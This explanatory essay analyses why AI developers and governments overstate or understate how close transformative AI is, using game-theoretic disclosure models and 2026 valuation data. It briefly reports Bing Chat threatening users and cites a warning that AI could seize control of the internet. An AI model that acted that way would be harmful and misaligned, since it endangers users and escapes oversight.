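# Why AI developers and governments overstate or understate how close transformative AI is

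## Who says how close transformative AI is, and what they gain

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that would affect society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Whether it is three or thirty years away affects how much money goes into data centres, which laws legislatures pass and how people plan their careers. Most of what the public hears about how close it is comes from frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, and from governments that compete over the technology. The developers publish forecasts and test results about their own products, while the governments describe their own progress and that of other countries. Both stand to gain or lose depending on what their audiences believe.

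Speakers overstate, or hype, how close transformative AI is when they present it as closer than their own evidence supports. They understate, or downplay, it when they present it as further away than that evidence supports, which they can also do by staying silent. A forecast that turns out wrong was not necessarily an overstatement, because the test is whether it fit the evidence the speaker had. A motive to misstate also doesn't prove that anyone has done so.

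### Terms with movable thresholds

Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, set out the term "transformative AI" for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that was deciding how much to spend on the risks. As well as comparing the change to the industrial revolution, he gave a more detailed test that AI could pass in any of three ways. It might do all the work of human scientists, unaided, in developing a technology that drives such a transition. It might perform, at roughly the cost of human labour, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs or over half of world wages. Or it might drive the transition directly, as surveillance or autonomous weapons. Karnofsky conceded that even this version left plenty of room for judgment. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) compares four published definitions, all somewhat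 ambiguous. Open Philanthropy later found that most newcomers took its definition to mean a far smaller change, of the size people usually mean by a "fourth industrial revolution".

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) loosely means AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks. It overlaps with transformative AI, but a system that greatly sped up science and could do little else might transform society without being AGI. There is no agreed test for AGI, and according to *Pathways to AGI* (2026), many definitions of it come from the companies that sell the models.

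Whether an AI system counts as AGI can depend on the definition used. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, used several rival definitions to assess the claim that current generative systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held under definitions that count task performance, but not under those that measure a psychological profile or how efficiently a system learns new skills. Under economic definitions, it could not be settled without evidence of AI replacing labour. One person chose and scored the definitions, using evidence from 2024 and 2025, so the individual results may already be out of date, but the overall pattern is harder to dismiss. The 2025 definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, summarised in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), also takes a well-educated adult as its standard,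 but it requires the adult's full versatility. On their own tests, they found AI badly deficient in basic abilities such as storing long-term memories. Two people can therefore compare the same model with a well-educated adult, describe it accurately and still disagree about whether AGI has arrived.

One company can also have several thresholds for AGI. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* defines it more loosely as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". A model that beat most people at exams might meet the looser definition while failing at most jobs.

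Under OpenAI's partnership contract with Microsoft, the arrival of AGI would have ended Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology, which gave OpenAI an interest in a low bar for AGI and Microsoft an interest in a high one. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the clause through its revisions. The news outlet The Information reported in December 2024 that the two companies had agreed to count AGI as achieved only when OpenAI's systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. A lucrative product with narrow abilities could in principle meet that test. Microsoft (2025) then announced that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. In April 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would run "independent of OpenAI's technology progress",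 which Willison interprets as the end of the clause.

Hanna and Bender (2025), in *The Myth of AGI*, cite the profit test in arguing that definitions of AGI mainly serve the financial interests of the people who offer them, or the beliefs of a fringe. That is probably an overstatement, since a survey two decades ago had already collected more than seventy definitions of intelligence, long before this much money depended on any of them. As Aguilera Briones points out, a definition is also not false just because its author profits from it, though such a definition makes a poor public standard.

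Speakers can avoid a firm claim by using vague verbs as well as vague nouns. *Startups and academics clash* (Barfield, 2025) quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, on systems that "start to point to AGI" and are "coming into view". Dario Amodei, who runs its rival Anthropic, said that AGI "could come as early as 2026". Later events could not prove either statement false, yet listeners come away with the impression of a date.

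Recursive self-improvement is defined even more loosely. It means AI systems designing and training their successors with little or no human work, but nobody has fixed how small the human share must be before the term applies. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a post of June 2026, reserves the term for a system that could develop its own successor fully autonomously, and the company says it has not reached that point. The post's subtitle nonetheless announces progress towards it, and its figures measure how far automation has gone. For example, Claude, Anthropic's model, wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May 2026.

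### What developers can see

A developer sees its models before release, its unpublished test results, and the speed of its own research, while outsiders see only what it chooses or has to publish. This gap is widest for internal deployment, in which a developer uses its own model within the company before or without releasing it publicly.

Anthropic argues that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI speeds up AI development, and that only evidence from inside a company can. It published such evidence with unusually frank caveats. Its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, a figure Anthropic calls almost certainly an overstatement of the productivity gain. In a poll of 130 research staff, the median answer was a fourfold increase in output, though the company expected the true effect to be somewhat lower. Anthropic also reported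 the rate at which Claude completed coding tasks, as judged by another instance of Claude. Readers cannot reproduce these figures, and Anthropic chose which ones to publish.

Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, describe how regulators depend on AI companies for information about internal models. Outsiders can learn about a released model from user reports, press coverage and independent research, but they learn about an internal model only if the company discloses something. Regulators cannot establish for themselves which internal systems exist, what they can do or how staff use them. In the nuclear industry, by contrast, government inspectors work on site with live monitoring data.

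Developers could tell outsiders more about the models they use internally. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes that they report how these models score on research benchmarks, what share of computing goes to them, how long they run without human steering and how many changes to the training process a human expert reviews. The paper also lists reasons developers might withhold such information. Rivals could infer a company's strategy, and an admission that models work with little oversight could attract regulators. Keeping safeguards secret could also benefit people outside the company, since attackers could use the details to get round them.

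Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic co-wrote *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), which acknowledges that substantial automation of AI research could occur out of outsiders' sight and that voluntary reporting is incomplete and uneven. The paper itself relies on Anthropic for its figures on the share of the company's research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision, which it puts at 26 per cent in August 2026, up from 1 per cent in March.

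Developers have private evidence about their present systems and the recent speed of progress, but not about when transformative AI will arrive. Anthropic's post includes a scenario in which the trend stalls for lack of a new idea, or of chips and electricity. The company thinks this unlikely but cannot rule it out from its internal data. An insider's forecast therefore deserves extra weight for its account of where AI is now, and rather less for its extrapolation from there.

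Outside experts are not always independent either. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) found in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that a prominent article on AI policy did not list industry affiliations held by five of its seventeen authors.

### Channels and audiences

How well anyone can check a claim depends on where it appears. Interviews and essays contain the boldest forecasts and go through no review. Others can often reproduce the scores in a benchmark report once the model is public, but the developer chooses which tests to feature. A system card, the report a developer publishes with a model on its abilities, tests and safeguards, is more detailed, but the developer is describing its own product. Regulatory notices may contain information that no public document does. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier models, requires quarterly summaries of the risks from internal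 use. Kwon and Casper note that these summaries are confidential and that the law provides no independent way to verify them.

Before selling shares to the public, a company files a prospectus, which has to set out the risks to investors. Anthropic filed one in October 2026. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* describes a tension between the company's valuation, which depends on AI spreading, and the filing's warning that AI could endanger humanity. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, reports that the risk section has 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing.

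Official speeches give government authority to claims about AI, sometimes including claims made by companies. At President Trump's January 2025 press conference on Stargate, a data-centre project, Masayoshi Son, head of the investment group SoftBank, promised that AGI was coming "very, very soon".

A speaker's incentives vary with the audience. In the table below, "closer" and "further" indicate whether the speaker has reason to make transformative AI seem nearer or more distant. The entries describe these incentives, not whether a given speaker acted on them.

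| Audience | Direction of pull | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Investors | Closer | Large future profits justify present spending |
| Customers | Closer | Buyers prefer the supplier they expect to lead |
| Recruits | Closer | Researchers want to be where the breakthrough happens |
| Regulators | Both | Further, to avoid duties and scrutiny; closer, to gain influence over the rules |
| Rivals | Both | Further, to hide a lead; closer, to discourage competition |
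| Voters | Both | Closer, to win support for spending; further, to calm fears about jobs and safety |
| Foreign governments | Both | Closer, to deter or impress; further, to avoid provoking a race |

A public statement reaches all of these audiences at once. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic published its post on recursive self-improvement while preparing to sell shares at a valuation of almost $1 trillion. It also planned to discuss the subject with lawmakers, according to Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026). Investors could read the post as a promise of growth, and legislators could read it as a request for rules. A reputation for capability can also harm a developer. Around the same time, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic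 to cut off foreign nationals from its two newest frontier models. The department cited undefined national security concerns, so the order cannot be traced to the post.

### Four explanations of a wrong claim

If a developer suggests that AGI is two years away and it is not, there are four possible explanations. The developer may be lying, which means asserting something they believe is false. They may be disclosing selectively, saying only true things but leaving out whatever would change the picture. They may hold a motivated belief, which is sincere but rests on evidence they examined too leniently because they welcomed the conclusion. Or they may have made an honest error, reasoning fairly but turning out to be wrong. The same four explanations apply when someone suggests that AGI is far off and it is near.

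Microsoft's handling of its Bing Chat assistant is an example of selective disclosure. After the launch in February 2023, users found that the assistant sometimes turned hostile and threatened them. Microsoft patched the product but, according to Casper and colleagues, never published an account of what had gone wrong. They infer that the motive was public relations.

Barfield's article contains two rival explanations for bold forecasts. Kristian Kersting, an AI researcher at the Technical University of Darmstadt, sees them as a sales strategy. He says that companies have made large investments that "have to pay off", and that warnings of danger make the public dependent on the firms that issue them. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University suggests that people who are optimistic about present techniques are more likely to work for the companies. If so, the companies' leaders would sound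 just as confident even if they were all honest and their salaries didn't affect their judgment. In a survey by a US-based AI research association, over three-quarters of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. This shows that academics and company leaders disagreed as of early 2025, but both explanations fit that disagreement equally well.

Internal documents would be the best evidence for telling these explanations apart. They could show that a private estimate differs from the public one, which would suggest lying or selective disclosure. If the two estimates match, that rules out a lie about the date, but motivated belief and honest error remain possible.

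Cases where a developer tells different audiences different things are easier to find but harder to interpret. In September 2026 Amodei warned that within six months to a year AI might be able to direct a mass of agents to seize control of the whole internet. Anthropic's prospectus a month later was vaguer. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* (Boston 25 News) quotes its warning that AI systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the company was downplaying the danger to sound like a normal business, but Mills found some of the most extreme risk factors in history in the same filing. The contrast with Amodei's warning is weak evidence of understatement, because lawyers write risk factors to limit liability rather than to forecast, and saying that something could happen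 is consistent with believing it might happen within a year. A stronger case would need Anthropic's own estimate of the timing from the same weeks.

A company's conduct can contradict what it says about how close transformative AI is. If a company told regulators that automated research was remote while handing most of its own research to AI, it would be hard to defend as merely mistaken. Conduct that matches a company's statements is weaker evidence that the company believes them. Mowshowitz reads recursive self-improvement as the core of Anthropic's business plan and puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. A company might make such commitments because it believed its forecasts, or only because it believed investors would keep funding it.

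None of this distinguishes motivated belief from honest error, since the speaker is sincere in both cases. The pattern of mistakes helps somewhat. Honest errors should fall in both directions and shrink as evidence comes in, while motivated errors should favour the speaker's interests and persist despite contrary evidence. But if optimists choose to join AI companies, the companies' errors will lean the same way even if self-interest plays no part. A better test would follow individual forecasters as they join AI companies, leave them or sell their shares, and check whether their predicted dates for transformative AI change when their interests change.

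## When a statement by an interested party can be believed

Listeners cannot see a developer's private estimate of when transformative AI will arrive, but they can ask whether the developer would say the same thing if the opposite were true. If it would, the statement contains no information. Economists have built models on this test in which speakers and listeners understand each other's motives. In equilibrium, the speaker says whatever best serves its interests given how listeners interpret it, and the listeners' interpretation is right on average.

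### Talk that costs nothing

Cheap talk is a statement that the speaker loses nothing by making and that nobody can check. A chief executive's forecast in an interview comes close to cheap talk. Suppose an executive wants listeners to believe that transformative AI is as close as possible, whatever the truth. Smith's notes for a Stanford course, *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 9*, prove that such a speaker conveys no information. If one statement made AI look closer than another, every such speaker would choose it, so listeners would learn nothing from hearing it.

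Talk becomes informative when the speaker and listener want partly the same thing. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that the speaker can then reveal which of several ranges the truth lies in, but not where in that range. *Lecture 4* of an MIT course (Wolitzky, 2024) works through a simple case in which the truth is a number between 0 and 1, and every value is equally likely. Applied to AI, 0 would mean that transformative AI is very far off and 1 that it is very near. The speaker knows the number, and the listener wants to guess it accurately. The speaker wants the guess to be 0.1 too high, and is worse off the further it is from that target, in either direction. A developer might want this if mild optimism attracted money but wild optimism later angered investors.

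Suppose a developer wants listeners' estimate to be 0.1 higher than its own. Listeners can't rely on exact numbers from this developer. If they took the numbers at face value, a developer whose own estimate was 0.5 would report 0.6. If they expected this and subtracted 0.1, the developer would report 0.7, and so on until the numbers meant nothing. Listeners can still believe the developer's choice between broad categories, because moving up a category would raise their estimate by more than the developer wants.

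With two categories, "far" and "near", the break between them must fall where the speaker doesn't mind which one it uses. Call that point t. Listeners who hear "far" guess the middle of the lower range, t/2. Those who hear "near" guess the middle of the upper range, (t + 1)/2. A speaker exactly at t wants a guess of t + 0.1, which must lie halfway between the two:

t + 0.1 = t/2 + 1/4, so t = 0.3

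"Far" therefore means anything from 0 to 0.3, and listeners who hear it guess 0.15, while "near" means anything from 0.3 to 1 and leads them to guess 0.65. A developer at 0.2 wants listeners to guess 0.3. Saying "far" makes their guess 0.15 too low and saying "near" makes it 0.35 too high, so the developer truthfully says "far".

A third category would not fit. Each category has to be wider than the one below it by four times the bias, or 0.4 here, so three would need a range of more than 1.2. For any bias b, the boundary between two categories is at 0.5 − 2b. That boundary reaches 0 when the bias is 0.25, and at that bias or above, the speaker conveys nothing.

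The lower category is less than half as wide as the upper one, so a developer inclined to exaggerate is more precise when its news is disappointing. Listeners allow for the bias, so they aren't fooled on average. They do lose detail, but less than one might expect, since the two words still remove 63 per cent of the uncertainty, measured by the variance of the listener's error.

A listener who faces a yes-or-no choice has less protection. Suppose an investor should fund a data centre only if the number is above 0.5. Under a version of the model that Smith sets out, a developer with the same bias of 0.1 recommends the project whenever the number is above 0.4. The investor knows this but should still follow the advice, because the number averages 0.7 when the developer recommends the project. The investor therefore funds the project 60 per cent of the time, when full information would justify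 it only 50 per cent of the time. Legislators voting on a bill are in much the same position.

Relative claims can be more credible than absolute ones. Wolitzky gives the example of a seller with two goods who wants the buyer to take either one. The seller has no reason to lie about which is better, and telling the buyer raises the chance of a sale from one half to two thirds. Similarly, a developer that wants to seem advanced in everything might still be believable when it says its models are further along in coding than in robotics. Wolitzky questions how robust the result is, since even a slight preference for selling one good might undo it.

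Disagreement between AI developers about dates is poor evidence that one is lying, because they can disagree honestly. In principle, a listener could make developers honest by threatening to respond to any disagreement in a way that hurts them all. But according to Wolitzky, this threat fails for a single question, such as a date, if speakers have large biases and occasionally make honest mistakes.

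### Facts a speaker can withhold but not fake

In verifiable disclosure, the speaker can withhold a fact but cannot falsify it. An example would be a benchmark score that outsiders can reproduce. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, studied a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and can conceal any of them but cannot misreport them. The buyer assumes that whatever the salesman conceals is as bad as it could be, which Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism", so the salesman's best response is to disclose everything. Milgrom credits the economist Sanford Grossman with essentially the same argument.

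Economists call this process unravelling. Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* illustrates it with students whose grade averages are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0. If only those above 3.8 disclosed, an employer would assume that a silent student averaged 2.9. Everyone between 2.9 and 3.8 would then do better by disclosing. Once they did, the employer would assume that a silent student averaged 2.45, and more students would disclose. This continues until only the student with the lowest average has nothing to gain from disclosing.

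Unravelling works only if listeners know which way the speaker would like to mislead them, and for AI, the worst news depends on who is listening. If a developer says nothing about its internal models, an investor should infer that they are weak, while a regulator worried about danger should infer that they are powerful.

It also requires listeners who can take in everything and notice when something is missing. In Milgrom's model of a buyer who can absorb only a fixed number of facts, the salesman reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that none of the others is better than the worst one reported. A reader of a model announcement that features six benchmarks could similarly infer that the developer probably ran more and that these six are its best.

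A cost of disclosure stops the process early. Smith presents a model by Robert Verrecchia in which disclosure costs a firm a fixed amount, either because it must pay to produce the evidence or because others exploit what it reveals. If firms' values are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and disclosure costs 0.1, firms below 0.2 stay silent, and the market values a silent firm at 0.1. A firm worth exactly 0.2 gets 0.1 whether it discloses or stays silent. If the cost rises to 0.5, no firm discloses.

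*Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) explained why managers might stay silent even when disclosure would not affect their firm's future earnings. In the best-known version of the argument, as Smith presents it, listeners are unsure whether the manager knows anything, so they cannot tell whether a silent manager has bad news or no news. Suppose again that values are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and that the manager has a one in four chance of being uninformed. Smith's equation then implies that informed managers with values below one third stay silent, and that the market values a silent firm at one third instead of 0. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* likewise finds that unravelling fails when listeners doubt what the speaker knows.

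Both obstacles apply to AI developers. Disclosing how they use their models internally could help rivals and attackers. Outsiders also may not know whether a developer has measured, for example, how much AI speeds up its research, and a developer can avoid finding out by not running the test.

Smith cites research showing that firms in other industries often redact information from contracts they have to file, and that managers sometimes refuse to give figures on calls with investors. But managers also volunteer bad news more often than these models can explain, perhaps to build a reputation for candour or to avoid lawsuits. Silence is therefore a reason for suspicion, but not for the worst-case assumption that unravelling would justify.

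### One claim, two audiences

A developer speaks to investors and regulators at once, and has reason to tell them different things. *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) models this problem with a speaker who knows which of two states is true and two listeners who don't. Each listener chooses between two actions and wants the one that suits the true state. The speaker's payoff is the sum of what it gets from each listener. It can talk privately to one listener or publicly to both, and in either case its statements affect its payoff only by influencing what the listeners do.

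Suppose that transformative AI is either near or far. If investors believe it is near, a developer gains 3 if they are right, because the developer can soon turn their money into products, but only 1 if they are wrong, because the developer will disappoint them before long. If regulators believe it is near, they impose duties that lower the developer's payoff by 2, whether or not they are right. The developer gets 0 from investors or regulators who believe it is far. These numbers are invented to illustrate the model.

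In private, both developers would tell investors "near", since each gains if investors believe it. Both would tell regulators "far", since each saves 2 if regulators believe it. They would say these things whatever the truth, so rational investors and regulators ignore them, and only credulous ones end up with false beliefs.

In public, the developer has to tell investors and regulators the same thing. If it is near transformative AI, saying "near" gains it 3 from investors and loses it 2 from regulators, a net gain of 1. If it is far, saying "near" gains it 1 and loses it 2, a net loss of 1, so it says "far". It tells the truth in both cases, although neither audience could have believed it if addressed alone. Farrell and Gibbons call this mutual discipline. One of their examples is a firm that wants lenders to think its profits are high and its union to think they are low.

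The result depends on the cost of regulation. The table shows what each developer would gain or lose by saying publicly that transformative AI is near, if both audiences believed it.

| Regulatory cost | Near developer's net gain | Far developer's net gain | What they say in public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +2.5 | +0.5 | Both say "near" |
| 2 | +1 | −1 | Each tells the truth |
| 4 | −1 | −3 | Both say "far" |

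If regulation costs a developer 0.5, that is too little to deter one far from transformative AI from claiming to be close. If it costs 4, that is enough to make a developer close to transformative AI claim to be far from it. Public statements can be honest at any cost between 1 and 3. Outside that range, both developers make the same claim, so rational audiences would disregard it.

The range exists only because a near developer gains more from investors than a far one does. That seems plausible if investors eventually find out the truth, but the far developer could gain more, because a developer with weak technology may need outside money more than one with a successful product. If the far developer gained 3 and the near one gained 1, no regulatory cost would make both honest, because any cost that deterred the far developer would also deter the near one.

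Regulation must also burden a developer that exaggerates. Suppose the duties burden only companies that have dangerous models, so that the burden on a far developer is 0.5 instead of 2. The far developer could then gain by telling everyone it is near. Rules aimed only at dangerous models may be better policy in other ways, but they discourage hype less.

Public statements can be less honest than private ones. Suppose a developer also briefs a government security agency, and gains 0.5 whenever the agency has an accurate picture, because the agency can then help protect the developer's models. In private, the developer tells the agency the truth. If investors are listening too, a developer far from transformative AI gains 1 from them by saying "near" and loses only 0.5 with the agency, so it exaggerates and the agency learns nothing. Farrell and Gibbons call this subversion, and suggest that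 it could reduce public treaty negotiations to posturing. If an accurate picture were worth 1.5 to the developer, the agency's presence would make it honest with investors as well. There is therefore a case for confidential reporting to government when the developer and the agency want the same thing, and for publication when they don't.

A developer may also prefer to stay silent or vague. Investors might fund it on a modest chance of enormous profits, while legislators might wait for strong evidence before acting. Without any information, investors would behave as if AI were near and legislators as if it were far. In the example with a cost of 2, a developer close to transformative AI would get 3 from silence and 1 from telling the truth, while a developer far from it would get 1 from silence and 0 from the truth. Farrell and Gibbons show that such a speaker may refuse to speak publicly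 even though honest public talk is possible. A vague forecast like Sam Altman's could serve the same purpose, but people who are uncertain also talk that way.

*Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*, by Battaglini and Makarov, supports the basic mechanism with a laboratory experiment involving one speaker and several listeners. Speakers passed on more information when the theory allowed an honest equilibrium than when it predicted uninformative statements, and adding a second audience changed what they told the first. The researchers set how far the participants' interests conflicted, whereas outsiders can only guess at a developer's payoffs.

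### Capital markets and competitors

Accounting researchers have studied a similar conflict in firms that want to impress investors without encouraging competitors. *Financial disclosure policy in an entry game* (Darrough and Stoughton, 1990) models an established firm that faces one potential entrant and can disclose verifiable information. According to Smith's summary, the firm discloses everything when the entrant is already optimistic about the market or can enter it cheaply, because the entrant will probably enter anyway and the firm might as well impress investors. When the entrant is pessimistic or would find entry expensive, disclosure could persuade it to enter, so the firm may withhold some or all of what it knows.

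In Alfred Wagenhofer's 1990 model, which Smith also covers, good news from a firm may provoke a response that hurts it from an outside party, such as a competitor or regulator, and the better the news, the likelier the response. In some equilibria the firm discloses only moderate news. It hides the best results to avoid provoking a response and the worst to protect its share price. By the same logic, outsiders might be unable to tell whether an AI developer's silence means a breakthrough or a disappointment.

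Whether good news provokes competitors depends on whether it concerns the whole market or one firm, a distinction Smith makes. Evidence that a widely known training method will soon lead to AGI would encourage every competitor to invest, but a developer would be keen to publicise evidence that it has a method nobody else can copy, because that might discourage them. Darrough (1993), in *Disclosure Policy and Competition*, compared firms that compete on price with firms that compete on how much they produce, and the models in this literature produce very different results depending on such assumptions. They can explain why a firm might withhold good news, but they can't establish that a particular AI developer is doing so.

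Frank Gigler's 1994 model is the closest to the two-audience example. As Smith describes it, a firm has to raise a fixed sum by selling shares before it competes with a rival. Claiming that demand is high raises the share price but leads the rival to produce more. The firm cannot usefully inform either investors or the rival in private, but in public it can convey which broad category demand falls into, as in Crawford and Sobel's model. Such an equilibrium is sure to exist when the sum the firm needs is neither very small nor very large. The regulatory example similarly showed that opposing pressures keep a speaker honest only when neither is much stronger than the other.

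### Signals that cost too much to fake

A speaker can also back up a claim with a costly signal, an act that is informative because it would not be worthwhile for someone whose claim was false. The classic example is Michael Spence's 1973 model of education, in which, as Milgrom describes it, talented workers try to signal their talents to employers. More talented workers get more education, usually because they find studying easier, so employers can infer talent from a degree even if the degree taught nothing useful.

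If convincing investors that transformative AI is near is worth 3 to a developer close to building it and 1 to a developer far from it, an act that costs 2 and convinces them is worthwhile only for the close developer. Investors who see the act can therefore believe the claim. The act can be pure waste. *On Cheap Talk and Burned Money* (Kartik, 2005) studies speakers who can destroy money as well as talk, which can allow them to convey more than they could by talking alone.

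Regulation had this effect in the two-audience example, where it reduced the payoff from saying "near" by 2. But a student pays for a degree even if it doesn't impress employers, while a developer faces the regulatory penalty only if regulators take its claim seriously and act on it. If regulators dismissed these claims as marketing, the penalty would disappear, and far developers would have every reason to say "near" too.

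Developers' commitments to buy computing power are weaker evidence that their leaders believe their own forecasts than the amounts suggest. Leaders who doubted the forecasts could still make these commitments if outside investors bore the loss, or if they expected demand for existing products to cover the cost. A founder's refusal to sell shares at a high price would be stronger evidence, because a founder who thought the price was based on hype would expect to lose money by keeping them.

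Most real communication falls between cheap talk and costly signals. Kartik (2003), in *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk*, points out that speakers usually have several channels and that misrepresentation has consequences for them in only some of these. An AI executive can make a bold forecast in an interview at little risk, while a false statement in a prospectus can lead to legal penalties. If the two differ, the prospectus deserves more weight on facts about the present, although it may contain no forecast.

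### Where AI departs from the models

The speaker in these models knows the truth, but no developer knows when transformative AI will arrive. Crawford and Sobel's result can still hold, because the number between 0 and 1 can stand for the speaker's best estimate. Mutual discipline holds only in part, because opposing audiences can deter lies but can't prevent false statements that come from motivated belief or honest error. A developer that is far from transformative AI but sincerely believes it is near expects to gain 3 and lose 2 to regulation by saying "near" in public, so it says "near", just as a developer that really was near would.

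Loose definitions also weaken the restraint that comes from addressing investors and regulators at the same time. A developer that says AGI is near might lead investors to imagine a very profitable product and regulators to imagine a useful but harmless assistant. The developer could then attract investors without alarming regulators, as if it had told each group something different in private. A claim about a specific ability, such as completing a month-long software project unaided, leaves less room for different interpretations, and outsiders could eventually check it.

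Private channels are less private in practice than in the models. Investors can read what a developer tells legislators, and legislators can read its prospectus. This pushes developers towards addressing both audiences at once. Their statements become more credible when the pressures from the two audiences balance, but less credible when the presence of one audience gives a developer reason to mislead the other. Some channels remain private, such as the confidential summaries required by SB 53.

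Audiences also respond to each other. Farrell and Gibbons assume for simplicity that one listener's actions don't affect the other, but investors lose money if regulators delay a product. Suppose the prospect of regulation halved the value of investors' belief, to 1.5 for a near developer and 0.5 for a far one. A regulatory cost of 2, which made both developers honest before, would now lead both to say "far".

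Reputation, which Farrell and Gibbons deliberately leave out, could make speakers more honest than these models predict. But it is a weak check on forecasts of transformative AI, because it may take years to show that a forecast was wrong, and the developer may have raised its money by then.

In these models, listeners also know what the speaker stands to gain. Investors may have a fair idea of a developer's need for money, but few voters could say whether that need currently outweighs its fear of regulation. Voters who don't know this cannot tell whether to treat the developer's forecast as too early or too late.

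## Why developers overstate: money, talent and influence

Investors in a frontier developer pay mainly for future profits. Anthropic and OpenAI both made operating losses in the third quarter of 2026, yet by November investors valued each at more than $1 trillion. These valuations depend on what people expect future models to do and how soon, and the developers supply much of the evidence for those expectations.

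### How a nearer date raises the price

A profit is worth less today the longer investors have to wait for it. Suppose investors think a developer has a one in five chance of building AGI and would be worth $10 trillion on the day it succeeded, and they want a return of 15 per cent a year. That chance is worth about $0.5 trillion now if they expect AGI in ten years, and about $1.3 trillion if they expect it in three. The numbers are only illustrative, but these investors would pay about 2.7 times as much for the developer if they expected the earlier date, even though its chance of success is the same.

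A nearer date for AGI also reduces how much a loss-making company has to raise before then. OpenAI lost $10.9 billion from operations in the third quarter on revenue of $10 billion, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). At that rate, the $122 billion it raised in March would cover a little under three years of losses. That money might last if AGI arrives in two years, but if it takes ten, the company would need hundreds of billions more from later investors, and issuing new shares would reduce existing holders' stakes.

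OpenAI's March funding round valued it at $852 billion. In its next round, it sought at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, but settled for less. It received the first $11 billion on 6 November at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026). The total soon reached $15 billion, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*.

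Anthropic's valuation was $965 billion in May. In November it raised $81.3 billion by selling 980 million shares to the public at $83 each, and another $26 billion by selling shares privately. At the first day's closing price of $97.17, The National's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price after volatile Nasdaq debut* (2026) values the company at $1.27 trillion counting only the shares now outstanding, and $1.75 trillion including shares it has promised but not yet issued. The higher figure is about 26 times Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue. OpenAI's valuation was about 31 times its own annualized revenue, though The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) notes that the two companies have historically calculated revenue differently.

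An investor could justify such prices by expecting only very good software, not AGI. Anthropic's revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, and much of it came from customers who use its models to write code, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever*. If revenue quadrupled and 30 per cent of it became profit, the company would earn about $80 billion a year, and a $1.75 trillion valuation would be a fairly ordinary 21 times earnings.

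Anthropic is betting that AI will transform the economy more profoundly than industrialisation, electricity and the internet, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (2026). Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic also says in the prospectus that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to achieve recursive self-improvement.

A developer doesn't have to convince the average investor of a bold forecast. When Anthropic went public, it needed buyers for only about one in thirteen of its outstanding shares, and the price they paid set the value of the rest. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) quotes a comment on the "wildly different opinions" about the company's future profits. When opinions differ that much, the most optimistic investors bid the most, and they are probably also the most likely to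 believe such a forecast.

But developers can't raise their valuations at will. In September 2026, Amodei warned that AI might soon be able to seize control of the internet. By early November, some investors had cut their estimates of Anthropic's likely value from $2 trillion to about $1.5 trillion as demand for AI investments weakened, according to Journal du Net's *OpenAI lève 11 milliards de dollars pour une valorisation de 1 250 milliards* (2026). Concern about the cost of data centres apparently outweighed any effect the warning had on expectations.

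### Pay in shares and contracts for chips

Developers pay their researchers partly in shares. OpenAI's share-based pay came to $2.6 billion in the third quarter, on top of the operating loss, according to Interfax-Ukraine. A company needs fewer shares to hire someone when its share price is higher. A grant worth $1 million took about 12,000 Anthropic shares at the offer price and 10,300 at the first day's close. A recruit who expects AGI within three years may also value the shares above their market price and accept a smaller grant than a sceptic would.

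Once hired, researchers have a financial stake in the belief that attracted them. Gulf News reports that Anthropic's listing made thousands of employees millionaires. Anyone whose savings grow with expectations of AGI has a reason to examine the evidence for it leniently, even if nobody tells them to exaggerate. Altruistic employees have a similar incentive, because Anthropic intends 5 per cent of its shares for a public benefit fund, according to Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026). Those shares would be worth more than $60 billion at the first day's closing price.

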